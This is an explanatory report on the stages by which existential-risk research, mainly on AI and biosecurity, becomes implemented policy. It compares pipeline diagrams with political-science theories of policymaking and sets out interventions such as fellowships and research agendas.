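# From existential risk research to implemented policy: the stages, and which interventions act at each

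## The stages and the people who mapped them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual candidates are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, large asteroids and advanced AI systems that escape human control. A small field of researchers in university centres, think tanks and charities studies these risks, and most of their output is text, such as estimates, models, warnings and recommendations. A finding lowers a risk only once an authority, such as a parliament, ministry, regulator or sometimes a company's board, decides to act on it and other people carry out the decision.

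Most of the people who turn a finding into policy are not the researchers who made it. Somebody has to turn the conclusion into a specific proposal and interest officials in it, and somebody has to vote or sign. Then civil servants have to write the guidance, hire the inspectors and check that people comply. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities. He argues in the executive summary that neither technical research nor policy research reduces risk unless governments act. He also calls advocacy aimed at implementation neglected, though others in the field dispute this.

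In this report, a policy is a rule or course of action that an authority has formally adopted, such as a statute, an executive order, a spending programme or a company's internal rulebook. The policy pipeline is the sequence of work that turns a research finding into a policy in force, and a stage is one kind of work in that sequence. An intervention is something a funder, organisation or person does to make a stage work better. For example, drafting a bill is part of a stage, while funding a fellowship that puts a biologist in the office drafting it is an intervention.

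"Global catastrophic risk" is a related but looser term than "existential risk". The researcher Michael Aird collected definitions of it in *MichaelA's Quick takes*, a thread of notes he began in 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković count a catastrophe with 10 million deaths as global and one with 10,000 as too small, but don't say exactly where the threshold lies between them. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, which Aird calculates is 75 times the 10 million figure. On any of these definitions, a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, and from which civilisation fully recovered, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Many of the same policies would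 help against both, so a proposal can be sound existential-risk policy without mentioning existential risk.

A British case illustrates the route from research to policy, and how hard it is to tell who influenced the result. In the few months up to March 2021, Sam Hilton, later director of research at the charity incubator AIM, wrote a policy paper and talked to politicians and civil servants about how the government assesses risks. That month the UK's National Security Adviser wrote to thank him for his contribution to the Integrated Review, the government's statement of its security and foreign policy. The Review, published the same morning, included a commitment to "review our approach to risk assessment", including risks that cascade or compound, as he had been asking. Hilton finds it hard to know how much his input changed. Officials also still had to carry out the review, accept its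 results and change how they worked before risk assessment could improve.

### A diagram and a spectrum

Michael Aird drew *The x-risk policy pipeline & interventions for improving it* in the early 2020s, after a call with someone who wanted the existential risk (x-risk) research community to get better at causing useful policies. He gave himself at most 30 minutes to draw it. The drawing shows the steps from research to the implementation of good policies, with example actors, and a second layer of possible interventions attached to the steps they might help. A 2023 Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, introduces him as a former teacher and stand-up comedian who had come to co-lead AI governance and strategy at Rethink Priorities.

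The second layer is the part that matters to a funder. Whether to pay for more research is hard to answer in general, but it becomes easier to argue about once somebody has to say which step the research would help and whether proposals are currently failing at that step.

Aird wrote that his diagram probably ignores a lot of existing work on policymaking and makes the process look simpler and more one-way than it is. Political scientists have argued for decades over whether policy moves in stages at all. Aird named *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* as an example of relevant work he had not read. The guide, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, draws its tips from six of the centre's own dealings with policymakers and has a section on the disadvantages of engaging in policy at all. A half-hour sketch like Aird's is a good way to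 lay out questions, but it is not evidence about how governments behave.

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, January 2022) describes a similar picture at greater length, but for a narrower subject. AI governance is the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and Clarke covered only its "longtermist" part, whose members worry most about effects on the very long-term future. Clarke guessed that about 60 people were doing this work, and arranged the work along a spectrum from foundational to applied.

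Strategy research is the most foundational stage, and its purpose is to determine which high-level goals are worth pursuing. Even a study of how much computation the human brain performs can be relevant, because it informs estimates of when transformative AI (roughly, AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) might arrive, which affects the choice of goals. If it will arrive soon, slowly growing a large field of experts looks like a worse plan. The next stage is tactics research, the search for plans to reach a goal already chosen. One example is the windfall clause, a tool for distributing the benefits of AI for the common good. Its proponents hope it will weaken the incentive to race and reduce economic inequality.

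Clarke's third step, "policy development", is the same as policy design. It involves taking the plan and working out the precise request, the wording, and anything else in the local context that affects its chances. This deserves its own stage because details can make a policy fail. Clarke points out that a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. Advocacy comes next, and the skill there lies in choosing who should ask whom, and when. Implementation follows, when civil servants or companies put the policy into practice. Work further along the spectrum involves less solitary thinking and more meetings.

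The stages overlap. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, divides the research into work on problems, options and concrete proposals, and the last of these is already partly policy design. Later stages also inform earlier ones. For example, an advocate may learn in a meeting that nobody in the department has authority over what the proposal would regulate, so the drafters have to start again.

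One reader of Clarke's overview commented that many of the institutions in it are not motivated by longtermism, and that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, were. Another doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy research to implementation, and asked whether one in climate policy or nuclear risk had.

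### From the vote to the engineer's desk

*A Map to Navigate AI Governance*, the third map, appeared on the same forum on 14 February 2022, four weeks after Clarke's. Its authors had worked mainly on policy in the European Union, the United States, France and international bodies, and the map reflects that experience. More than half of its 17 activities take place after the point where a researcher would probably stop paying attention.

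They join the activities into three pathways. The one they call hard governance runs through binding law, and it goes like this:

1. Macro-strategy research sets overall directions and priorities.
2. Applied research takes up a single theme, such as AI and unemployment or AI and security. It draws on the first step only occasionally.
3. Think tanks, companies, campaigners or government agencies themselves turn the insights into recommendations for a particular jurisdiction.
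4. Advocates and lobbyists take the recommendations to lawmakers' staff, or build outside pressure through consultations, petitions and protests.
5. Lawmakers draft, amend and vote. In the EU the European Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council work on the text. The advocates' message is one consideration among many political, economic and legal ones.
6. Ministries and regulators write regulations and guidance that spell out what the law's broad terms require.
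7. Standards bodies sometimes go further and say what compliance means technically. For its AI legislation the EU handed them that job.
8. Now the rule enters the company. Compliance staff interpret it and work out what each way of obeying would cost.
9. The leadership adjusts its strategy so as to earn as much as the new requirements allow. It may drop a product or leave a market.
10. Quality assurance staff change their tests and procedures.
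11. The managers of AI development change how their teams work. They run different tests and document production differently, and the logs and records that pile up form what the authors call a "compliance trace".
12. Auditors, inspectors and market surveillance authorities check that trace, and regulators can issue warnings or fines.
13. Occasionally, after a few years, somebody evaluates whether the policy worked. The results sometimes lead to new recommendations, and the process starts again from step 3.

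Four of these steps come before the vote and eight after it. Clarke's spectrum groups the eight together as "implementation". The distinctions between them matter because nothing about an AI system changes until step 11, or step 9 if the leadership withdraws a product. A proposal can pass into law and then lose its force in a guidance document, a standards committee or a compliance department.

The return from step 13 to step 3 makes the process a loop, but it seems to be the least reliable part. The paper qualifies it twice, with "occasionally" and "sometimes". Some jurisdictions never evaluate their policies, according to the paper, while others are legally required to. Where evaluations do happen, politicians often use them to strengthen an ally or justify a change of course, with little regard to whether the policy did any good.

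The map is based on the experience of its authors and their colleagues, and the authors rated their own understanding of each activity as high or low. It is least reliable on industry norm-building, corporate compliance, coalition-building inside companies, and policy evaluation, where they rated their understanding as low. It also omits several areas, including military AI, trade and export controls, and international soft law such as the OECD's AI principles. A reader complained that journalists and film-makers were missing too. One author replied that scandals had influenced the relevant people only because advocates and advisers kept using them as an excuse to change a policy stance.

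When Aird posted his own diagram in the comments, the same author replied that the steps in the two "match almost exactly", despite different purposes and different people, and found this reassuring. I think it is only mildly reassuring, because the two diagrams may not be fully independent. The author had not seen Aird's diagram before but was not sure whether a co-author had. Both diagrams also came from the same community, whose members read much the same things, and the sequence of research, proposal, lobbying and law is standard in civics textbooks. This shared background could have produced similar diagrams even if the sequence is wrong.

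### The route through companies

The map's other two pathways avoid the legislature. In industry-wide self-governance, firms form a coalition, usually in response to a scandal or growing interest from regulators, and only occasionally because of research. If their common interests are strong and specific enough, they propose a technical standard to a standards body. If a standard seems too rigid or too political, they settle for a norm. The next stages are compliance, leadership and quality assurance, as they are for a law. Clarke counts such work as corporate policy and gives the example of norms for publishing AI research responsibly, on which the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, made recommendations.

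Company self-governance is even more compact. A group of employees or investors agrees on a change and presses the leadership to make it. The leadership responds with a new internal policy, a new team or a refusal, and compliance and quality assurance staff then adapt their procedures to the decision. If the dispute grows large enough, the public relations department advises the leadership on how conceding would affect the brand and the share price. The paper's examples include the employee protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon project for which Google had agreed to analyse drone footage.

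Some companies also have a standing procedure for hard cases. A developer or executive brings a problem to a Responsible AI team, which assembles legal, ethical and technical experts from inside and outside the firm. They consult the company's published principles and earlier decisions, and the new decision becomes a precedent for later cases. The process is a little like a court's, but the firm writes the rules, appoints the people who apply them and is the only party involved.

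This second route is attractive for existential risk because it is short. A company that develops the most advanced systems can change its testing rules without waiting for a parliament. But the short route fits the pipeline badly, because the people who design, adopt and carry out the policy may all work in one building. The stages then overlap or happen in a single meeting, and research may play no part. Adoption is also easier to reverse, since a company's leadership can usually withdraw an internal rule as easily as it made one, while a legislature has to vote again to undo a statute. The 2022 map includes Google's AI ethics board, marked "defunct", among its examples of corporate governance.

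The two routes meet in public hearings, where legislators who question executives put pressure on company policy while gathering support for a law. They also meet when a regulator accepts certification under an industry standard as sufficient evidence that a company meets its legal duties. A norm that began inside the industry can therefore gain legal force, though the 2022 map does not show this connection as a separate pathway.

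### Field-building, and the five stages

Clarke places field-building outside the spectrum. Field-building brings new people into a field and makes those already there more effective, through fellowships, introductory courses, research agendas, and ways for senior researchers to hire assistants. It is a family of interventions rather than a stage, because findings don't pass through it on their way to becoming policy. The people it supports may work at any stage years later, or in another profession.

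That makes its effects hard to attribute. Suppose a fellowship trains a researcher who writes two forgettable papers and then takes a job in a ministry, where she fixes a badly drafted clause. Anyone who judged the fellowship as a research intervention would call it a failure. The value of research itself is similarly hard to judge. Clarke borrows the political scientist Allan Dafoe's distinction between a "product model", in which research has impact when somebody uses its conclusions, and a "field-building model", in which it has impact by producing people with insight, connections and credibility. The second model is plausible, but it is also convenient for researchers, because it lets them count almost any project as useful even if nobody reads the result.

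The three maps support a division into five stages: research, policy design, advocacy, adoption and implementation. Clarke's spectrum has no separate place for adoption, the formal decision that gives a policy authority. The 2022 map rightly separates it, since the legislators who make that decision are different people from the advocates before them and the regulators after them. Evaluation goes with implementation because a policy can be evaluated only once it is in force.

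Interventions exist for every stage, though some address only part of one. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a smaller pipeline for a single policymaker, who moves from knowing that serious people see a problem, to being convinced, to becoming active, to championing safety even when that requires some sacrifice. An advocacy intervention might target just one of these transitions. For the final stage, Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the future* that governments will need new national and international institutions to carry out their AI governance efforts, and sketches a blueprint for them. The last column of the table lists the interventions aimed at each stage. For most of them, there is little evidence on whether they achieve their aims.

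| Stage | Typical actors | What goes in | What comes out | Interventions aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | University centres, think tanks, research teams in companies and the civil service | Open questions about a risk, data, officials' own questions | Goals worth pursuing (strategy research), plans for reaching them (tactics research), specific findings | Research fellowships, research agendas, assistants for senior researchers |
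| Policy design | Policy teams in think tanks, companies and NGOs; agency staff | Plans and findings, knowledge of one jurisdiction's law and politics | A specific proposal with definitions, duties, a responsible body and draft text | Policy fellowships, money for drafting teams, early contact with the officials who would run the policy |
| Advocacy | NGOs, think tanks, lobbying firms, companies' government-affairs teams, scientists who lend their names | A proposal, contacts, knowledge of who decides | Officials and voters who know the proposal and support it | Salaries for full-time advocates, training for researchers who brief officials (the CSER guide is one aid) |
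| Adoption | Legislators and their staff, ministers, political advisers, company boards | A proposal with backers, and the claims of its opponents and rivals | A statute, an order, a budget line or a company rule | Placement of people with technical knowledge in legislatures and ministries |
| Implementation | Ministries, regulators, standards bodies, auditors, company compliance staff | An adopted text, staff, money, legal powers, information | Guidance, standards, inspections and penalties, changed conduct, and sometimes an evaluation that leads back to policy design | New public institutions of the kind Stix describes, recruitment of technical staff, expert help for standards committees |

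## What political science says about policy made in stages

Long before Aird drew his pipeline, political scientists had a similar diagram. From the 1970s, their textbooks taught that policy moves through stages, but by the early 1990s some leading specialists wanted to abandon the idea. The theories they proposed instead lead to different advice about where to spend money.

### From seven functions to a cycle

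In 1956 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell listed seven functions that governments perform when they make decisions. Weible, Cairney and Yordy (2022), in *A Diamond in the Rough*, restate them in modern terms:

- intelligence: gathering information and planning
- recommending: pressing the government to decide in a particular way
- prescribing: formally enacting a policy
- invoking: setting up the legal and administrative machinery, including who enforces the policy
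- applying: carrying it out
- appraisal: evaluating the results
- termination: ending it

Lasswell's 1956 list of functions did not imply an order, and more than one body can perform the same function. Legislatures, agencies and courts can all enact policy, and private organisations sometimes share the work. The list was therefore useful for comparing countries whose constitutions divide power differently.

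Lasswell's functions were put in order only later. Charles Jones adapted them in a 1970 textbook and coined the term "policy cycle". Garry Brewer, a student of Lasswell's, then recast them as six phases that a policy passes through over time, and by 1971 Lasswell himself had begun to describe them as a sequence. Weible and colleagues think the cycle caught on partly because it resembles how a sensible person makes a decision, by identifying the problem, comparing the options, choosing one, carrying it out and seeing whether it worked.

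The usual textbook version of the policy cycle has five stages. In agenda setting, officials start to treat something as a problem they should deal with. Formulation produces possible responses, adoption gives one of them authority, and implementation and evaluation follow. From formulation onwards, the cycle looks much like the existential-risk pipeline, but it starts with a problem that officials have noticed, whereas the pipeline starts with a research finding. In the pipeline, getting officials to notice is one of the many jobs of advocacy.

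*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the limits on policymakers' attention and resources, which let only some problems onto the agenda. Governments never adopt some of the policies they put there. The five-stage pipeline has no stage for termination, the last of Lasswell's functions, though a government that quietly drops a preparedness programme after four years undoes the work of all five stages.

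### Three objections to the cycle

Paul Sabatier, a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, led the criticism of the stages model. In *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier (1991) wrote that the model "has outlived its usefulness and must be replaced". He had spent years studying implementation, one of the stages, so he was criticising a tradition he had worked in. Sabatier (2005) gives three reasons for his view in *From Policy Implementation to Policy Change*.

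The most basic criticism of the stages model is that it includes no cause that moves a policy from one stage to the next. It doesn't explain, for example, why one bill is adopted and twenty others fail. Nowlin's (2011) review of the field, *Theories of the Policy Process*, lists this among the major criticisms. It should worry funders in particular, because without a known cause, they can't predict what spending another £100,000 at a given stage would change.

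The stages also often happen out of order. Evaluations of old programmes help to set the agenda for new ones. Officials also do much of the formulating after adoption, when they must decide what a vague law means in order to implement it. The 2022 map of AI governance allows for this. An advocate who stops working on a bill once it has passed may miss the most important decisions.

Sabatier's third objection convinced him that the model could not be repaired. The model follows one major law from its creation to its evaluation, but most policy fields contain many laws and programmes at several levels of government, all at different stages. He cites Kenneth Hanf's study of air pollution in the Netherlands, which started from the people and firms dealing with the problem rather than from a law. Hanf concluded that energy policies and the price of alternative fuels affected firms' pollution control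 more than the government's pollution control programmes did. Someone who traced only a pollution law through its stages would have missed these larger influences. Similarly, a biosecurity campaigner who follows one bill through parliament might overlook a change in research grant conditions that affects more laboratories.

### Multiple streams

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) described policymaking differently, based on the US federal government. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that his framework deals with ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. It has three largely separate streams of activity. The problem stream consists of information about conditions in the world and the effects of past policies. In the policy stream, researchers, officials and advocates work out proposals. The politics stream includes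 elections and contests for leadership. Occasionally a window opens in which somebody can join a recognised problem to a workable proposal that politicians see an advantage in approving.

The streams move at different speeds, and most of the practical advice follows from that. Attention to a problem can jump in a week, but proposals take much longer because they have to circulate among specialists and "soften", as Kingdon put it, before people accept them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that many windows open but most close before anyone can use them. A team that starts drafting on the day of a disaster will probably finish after politicians have turned to other issues.

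Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" therefore start with a solution rather than a problem, the reverse of the pipeline's order. They "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" until a suitable problem arises (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). The same proposal might be offered in response to a flood, a scandal or a spending review.

A funder who accepts this account would pay for finished proposals and for someone to keep them up to date. It would also want people who are close enough to government to notice a policy window and free enough to work on nothing else for three months. Spending money to open the window seems less worthwhile, at least in a large political system. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, and Power to Persuade takes this to mean that their environment matters more than their actions. But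 in a small technical field with a dozen officials, one persistent person may have more influence over what counts as a problem.

Policy windows are much easier to identify afterwards, because any success can be explained by an open window and any failure by a closed or missed one. In 1991 Sabatier wanted more analysis of what creates windows, and more attention to the courts and agencies that act after a reform. He also thought Kingdon portrayed researchers as too apolitical. Decades of applications have done little to make the theory more precise. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that the metaphor's flexibility is a weakness, because most scholars describe it superficially and struggle to apply it systematically. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, attribute this largely to its intuitive appeal and how easy it is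 to pick up. These problems don't make it bad advice to have a proposal ready, but nobody should expect the theory to predict when a window will open.

### Advocacy coalitions

Sabatier's own alternative, which he developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith in the 1980s, starts with the people who argue about a problem. These legislators, civil servants, campaigners, researchers and specialist journalists, among others, form what he calls a policy subsystem. Those who share basic beliefs about the problem and coordinate their efforts make up an advocacy coalition, and a subsystem may have two to five coalitions. Brokers, who mainly want to reduce the conflict, look for compromises between the coalitions, and government decisions result from this contest.

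The theory sorts beliefs into three layers by how hard they are to change. Deep core beliefs, such as the relative importance of liberty and equality, come largely from childhood and hardly change. Policy core beliefs apply these to a whole policy field. They include views on how serious a problem is and whether governments or markets should handle it, and they are nearly as hard to change. Secondary beliefs concern detailed rules, budgets and local conditions, and evidence can change them. In AI policy, whether developers should need a licence would be a policy core question, while how much computing power should trigger the requirement would be a secondary one.

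Coalitions last because of how their members treat information. According to Sabatier, members filter out evidence that conflicts with their beliefs and remember defeats better than victories, so they see their opponents as nastier, less reasonable and more powerful than they probably are. He calls this the "devil shift". Members of a coalition trust each other and can adjust details together, but a report from the other side rarely converts anyone. Coalitions tend to stay stable for a decade or more, and big changes in policy usually follow outside shocks. For example, oil prices, the Republican victories of 1980 and decisions in tax and energy policy all affected US air pollution policy.

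This favours supporting organisations that can last at least ten years and helping them find allies inside agencies and legislatures. Many officials already belong to a coalition, so a funder would not assume that they read evidence neutrally. To help opponents learn something, Sabatier suggests choosing questions that are important and technically tractable but not central to anyone's beliefs, and debating them in a professional forum where neither side can ignore the other.

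Researchers have tested the theory more systematically than its intuitive textbook rivals. By 1999 they had applied it in at least 34 published cases, most of them disputes over energy, the environment or social policy. The early studies supported the claim that coalitions are stable and people use analysis mainly to win arguments. They also raised doubts about the theory's neat layers of belief and its neglect of plain self-interest. That neglect is a serious gap when the theory is applied to AI policy, where companies have billions of dollars at stake.

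The age of the coalitions also matters. Almost all the cases studied with the Advocacy Coalition Framework came from rich democracies with mature policy subsystems, where coalitions had often been fighting for decades. The coalitions in AI policy are much younger. By 2005, Sabatier had also stepped back from the claim that major change needs an outside shock. He listed possible reasons why nobody had used the framework to study university reforms, including that it might not be useful for understanding anything.

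### Punctuated equilibrium

Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in the early 1990s, explains why policies tend to stay the same for years and then change abruptly. It draws partly on Kingdon, as Cairney and Jones point out, but it addresses the overall pattern of change and explains it mainly by limited attention. Neither people nor the organisations they work in can process all the information that reaches them, and procedures and competing demands add friction. Governments therefore ignore most signals for a long time and then respond disproportionately to a few.

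Suppose the case for tightening a laboratory safety rule grows by one unit a year, as accidents and inspection reports accumulate. A government with unlimited attention would tighten the rule by one unit every year. A real government needs a minister's time, space in the legislative calendar and the agreement of other departments, so it does nothing until the case has grown by ten units. Then it tightens the rule by ten units at once, or by fifteen if ministers overreact. After ten years the two governments have roughly the same rule, but the second left its rule unchanged for the first nine.

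Policy campaigns are hard to judge by their annual results, because a year without results looks the same whether success is a year away or the campaign is hopeless. Supporters of a bad campaign can always claim that success is near. Intermediate signs, such as new hearings or a second agency taking up the issue, help a little in telling the two cases apart.

A long quiet period follows a burst, and officials may have to work with a badly worded definition for a decade, so the text is worth checking before anyone is interested in it. A funder might also try to reduce the friction. A law that requires a review every three years, for instance, puts the issue on the calendar without a scandal. The theory describes how change is distributed across many policies and years better than it predicts when any particular policy will change.

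### What officials do with research

All three theories are about how policy changes. Carol Weiss, who studied the US government's use of social science, asked instead what happens to the research. Her 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, as summarised by AcaWiki, distinguishes several ways of using research.

Carol Weiss's knowledge-driven model runs from basic research through applied research and development to application, which is roughly the pipeline from research to policy described in this report. She considered it rare in the social sciences, because findings there are seldom compelling enough to be adopted on their own strength, and policymakers are unlikely to be receptive until the problem has become a political issue.

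In the problem-solving model, officials face a decision and research supplies the missing information. Weiss called this "wildly optimistic" as an account of what commissioned studies usually do. The model requires a clear decision and people with the authority to make it. The decision has to depend partly on information, and someone has to know which information is needed. The findings then need to be strong, relevant, easy to understand and on time, and they must not offend powerful interests. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky had found a few years earlier that implementation also depends on meeting many requirements.

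Research can matter in less orderly ways. In the interactive model, researchers pool what they know with many other groups, including journalists, planners, interest groups and political aides, and they sometimes have to decide before a study is finished. In the political model, the sides have already made up their minds and use research to argue for their positions. Weiss did not think this was always bad, because findings that already have supporters are more likely to affect the outcome.

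When officials use research tactically, its content may hardly matter. An agency can commission a study to deflect criticism, or fund academics who will later defend its budget. The pipeline leaves out such uses because it assumes that officials want to solve the problem. Howlett, Leong and Legrand (2025), in *Bad Public Policy*, criticise policy studies in general for assuming that governments are honest and do their best for the public.

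Weiss thought that most social research influences policy through enlightenment, a slow process in which concepts spread and change how people see an issue. Officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", she wrote in a 1977 article. US airline deregulation, which no single paper brought about, is a good example. According to Sabatier, economists' criticisms of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, built up gradually over the years before the change. Bad ideas can spread in the same way. Weiss warned that the process could amount to "endarkenment", and a striking but wrong estimate of extinction risk might spread further than a careful one. Her article also describes a seventh model, in which research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of their time.

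The pipeline describes the knowledge-driven model well and the problem-solving model fairly well, but misses much of what the other models describe. Some evidence does affect policy directly, as when census counts determine how many seats each US state gets in the House of Representatives. But the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) treats such cases as exceptions. It cites an estimate that formally evidence-based programmes received about $1.2 billion of the $670 billion in US non-military discretionary spending in 2011, less than 0.2 per cent. That figure leaves out evidence's slower influences on the rest of the spending, which are much harder to count.

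The use of research is hard to count, which affects every intervention that aims to increase it. At a 2024 workshop recorded in Penn State's *From Research to Policy and Back* (2024), the communication researcher Itzhak Yanovitzky said the field still lacked agreed definitions of "use" and "evidence" and agreed benchmarks for judging interventions. A funder who counts citations in government documents will mostly miss enlightenment and may reward tactical use.

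### What is left of the stages

The best defence of stages drops the claim that they happen in order. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Assessing the Stages Model*, a chapter in an open textbook, points out that the early authors wanted to describe policymaking and did not claim to have a complete theory of it. Weible and colleagues return to Lasswell's original idea of functions that people perform in any order and in many places. They accept that explaining how these functions affect each other requires a separate theory.

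Even without a fixed order, the functions make a useful checklist. Someone has to write the proposal, someone has to enact it, and someone has to receive the money and powers to enforce it. If nobody enforces the rule, it will probably have little effect, however well the other work was done. Some functions, most obviously evaluation, can also be hardly done at all. For each proposal, a funder can ask who is doing each job and which jobs nobody is doing.

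Studying the stages separately has also been productive. Sabatier credits the stages model with prompting excellent research on agenda setting, including Kingdon's, and on implementation. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, try to combine stages with streams, but warn against mistaking a metaphor for a model. The National Research Council observes that there is still no generally accepted explanatory model of policymaking, so it would be rash to base a whole budget on any one model.

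### A proposal that waits seven years

A small, hypothetical biosecurity institute has costed and drafted a law that would require hospitals and power companies to keep reusable respirators for staff who must work through a pandemic. The health ministry thanks the institute but does not act for seven years. In year eight, an outbreak abroad dominates the news for four months, and ministers want to be seen to act. The institute has £2 million to last ten years and must plan its spending in year one, without knowing that the delay or the outbreak will happen. The sums below are illustrative.

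| Theory the institute relies on | Before the window opens | Once it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Stages, read as a strict sequence | £2m on lobbying in years one to three, because the design is finished | Nothing left |
| Multiple streams | £0.7m to keep the draft current and one person in touch with the ministry | £1.3m for briefings, redrafting and extra staff |
| Advocacy coalitions | £1.4m over seven years on an alliance of health unions, emergency planners, officials and legislators | £0.6m to keep the alliance going through the vote and the first years of the law |
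| Punctuated equilibrium | £0.6m to test the text and costs, and £0.4m to interest other bodies, such as the workplace safety regulator | £1m for a short, intense push, including a clause that requires regular reviews |

A strict reading of the stages gives the worst plan, because the institute runs out of money five years too early. The other three plans all keep some money in reserve, but they differ in how much they spend on allies during the quiet years. The right amount depends on why the ministry did nothing. If everyone liked the proposal but nobody had time for it, a large reserve makes sense. If hospital managers opposed the cost, they will still oppose it during the outbreak, and four months is too short to build an alliance that can beat them. Sabatier designed his framework for issues with this kind of conflict over goals. The institute should therefore spend some of its first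 year finding out who objects.

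## Research: producing findings that policy can use, and training the people who do it

The respirator institute in the last example already had a costed and drafted law. Most existential-risk research starts much earlier, with a worry that an engineered virus might escape or that a company might train an AI system nobody can control. A minister can't do much with a worry alone, so by the end of this stage researchers need to produce a goal worth pursuing, a plan for reaching it, and some evidence that an official can check without having to trust the researchers.

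### From a worry about AI to a number of chips

Luke Muehlhauser writes in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that experienced people disagree on basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. At the time, he led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders. Slower progress would give safety researchers and legislators more time, but if only the careful developers slow down, the careless ones take the lead. Studying this question is strategy research because the answer affects which goals are worth pursuing.

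A researcher who can't settle a strategic question can still look for a goal that makes sense under either answer. For example, a government needs to know who is training the largest AI systems whether it wants to slow AI down or only wants early warning of a dangerous system. Giving governments that knowledge is an "intermediate goal", which Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines as a goal more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than any particular intervention.

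Tactics research then looks for something to measure, and one candidate is the amount of computation that goes into training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its developer must then notify the European Commission. A common rule of thumb for the total is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

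Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Increasing the parameters to 120 billion would put it just over.

The threshold also corresponds to an amount of equipment, which an inspector can check by counting chips and looking at electricity use. If a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,200 chips 90 days. Muehlhauser found CSET's research on the semiconductor supply chain especially informative, perhaps because a government can only track chips if it knows who makes them and where they go.

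### Laws that depend on unfinished research

The position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) compared official documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of technical research and found many gaps between them. For example, there was no method for verifying whether somebody was training a large model. Chips that limit or report their own computations were only a proposal.

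| What officials asked for | Where | What was missing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data without harmful biases | EU AI Act | An accepted technical definition of fairness |
| Notice of large training runs | EU AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 | A way to verify that a run is happening |
| Tests of a model's risks | EU AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 | Any tests at all for many risks, and confidence in the existing ones |
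| Recommendations that follow "mainstream values" | China's rules on recommendation algorithms | Safeguards that users can't get round |
| Detection of AI-generated content | US Executive Order 14110 | Reliable detection when the content has no watermark |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the AI Act is still law. In these cases governments acted before the research was ready, reversing the pipeline's order. If nobody can check compliance with a rule, it mostly burdens the firms that try to obey it. Reuel and colleagues also warn that badly designed registration or approval rules can protect large AI companies from smaller competitors.

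A funder can look for clauses like these and pay somebody to build the missing tool. Success is easier to recognise here than in most of the research stage, because a regulator either can or can't use the result. Choosing which tool to fund is harder. In IAPS's *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability. Each specialist saw only part of the list, so an area's score may depend on a handful of opinions.

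### Research as a product and research as training

A study of how to verify training runs could be useful under either of Allan Dafoe's two models of research. Under the product model, a regulator might adopt the method. Under the field-building model, the method might fail, but the researcher, who now understands chips, might later help a ministry write a different rule.

Under the product model, a supervisor should give a junior researcher a narrow question that an official has asked. Under the field-building model, the same researcher might do better with a broad question that teaches more, even if an expert could answer it faster. The field-building model is more attractive when nobody knows which decisions will matter, since expertise can transfer to other problems and a finished paper often can't. It still needs some test of success, and a funder could check where the researchers work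 five years later and whether officials consult them.

Research agendas help to produce findings that policy can use and to train researchers, and they cost little. An agenda lists open questions and explains why they matter. Muehlhauser found it difficult to define useful projects for people who don't share the longtermist view, and a good agenda can help to define them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says on its page for the *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* that its 2018 agenda helped to define the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which moved from technical research towards policy in 2023 and 2024, published the agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Its questions include how likely the world is to end up in a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which countries deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and how to make such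 a regime more stable.

### Three fellowship programmes

Research fellowships are the most direct attempt to train researchers. Fellowships that place people in government act at the adoption stage instead.

ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge, hosted 24 researchers for eight weeks in the summer of 2023. Each fellow worked on their own project with a mentor, and staff organised 34 events with speakers. The programme has since narrowed its focus from existential risk in general to AI. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a ten-week programme from January 2027 with a £10,000 stipend, plus meals, travel and visa help. At that rate, stipends alone for 24 fellows would cost £240,000.

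GovAI's seasonal fellowships last three months, and the London one in summer 2026 paid £12,000. Fellows in the winter programme spend two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a proposal, according to *Winter Fellowship 2026*. GovAI also runs an applied track for people who don't want research careers. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* says some of the roles most in demand are in operations, communications, research management and policy engagement.

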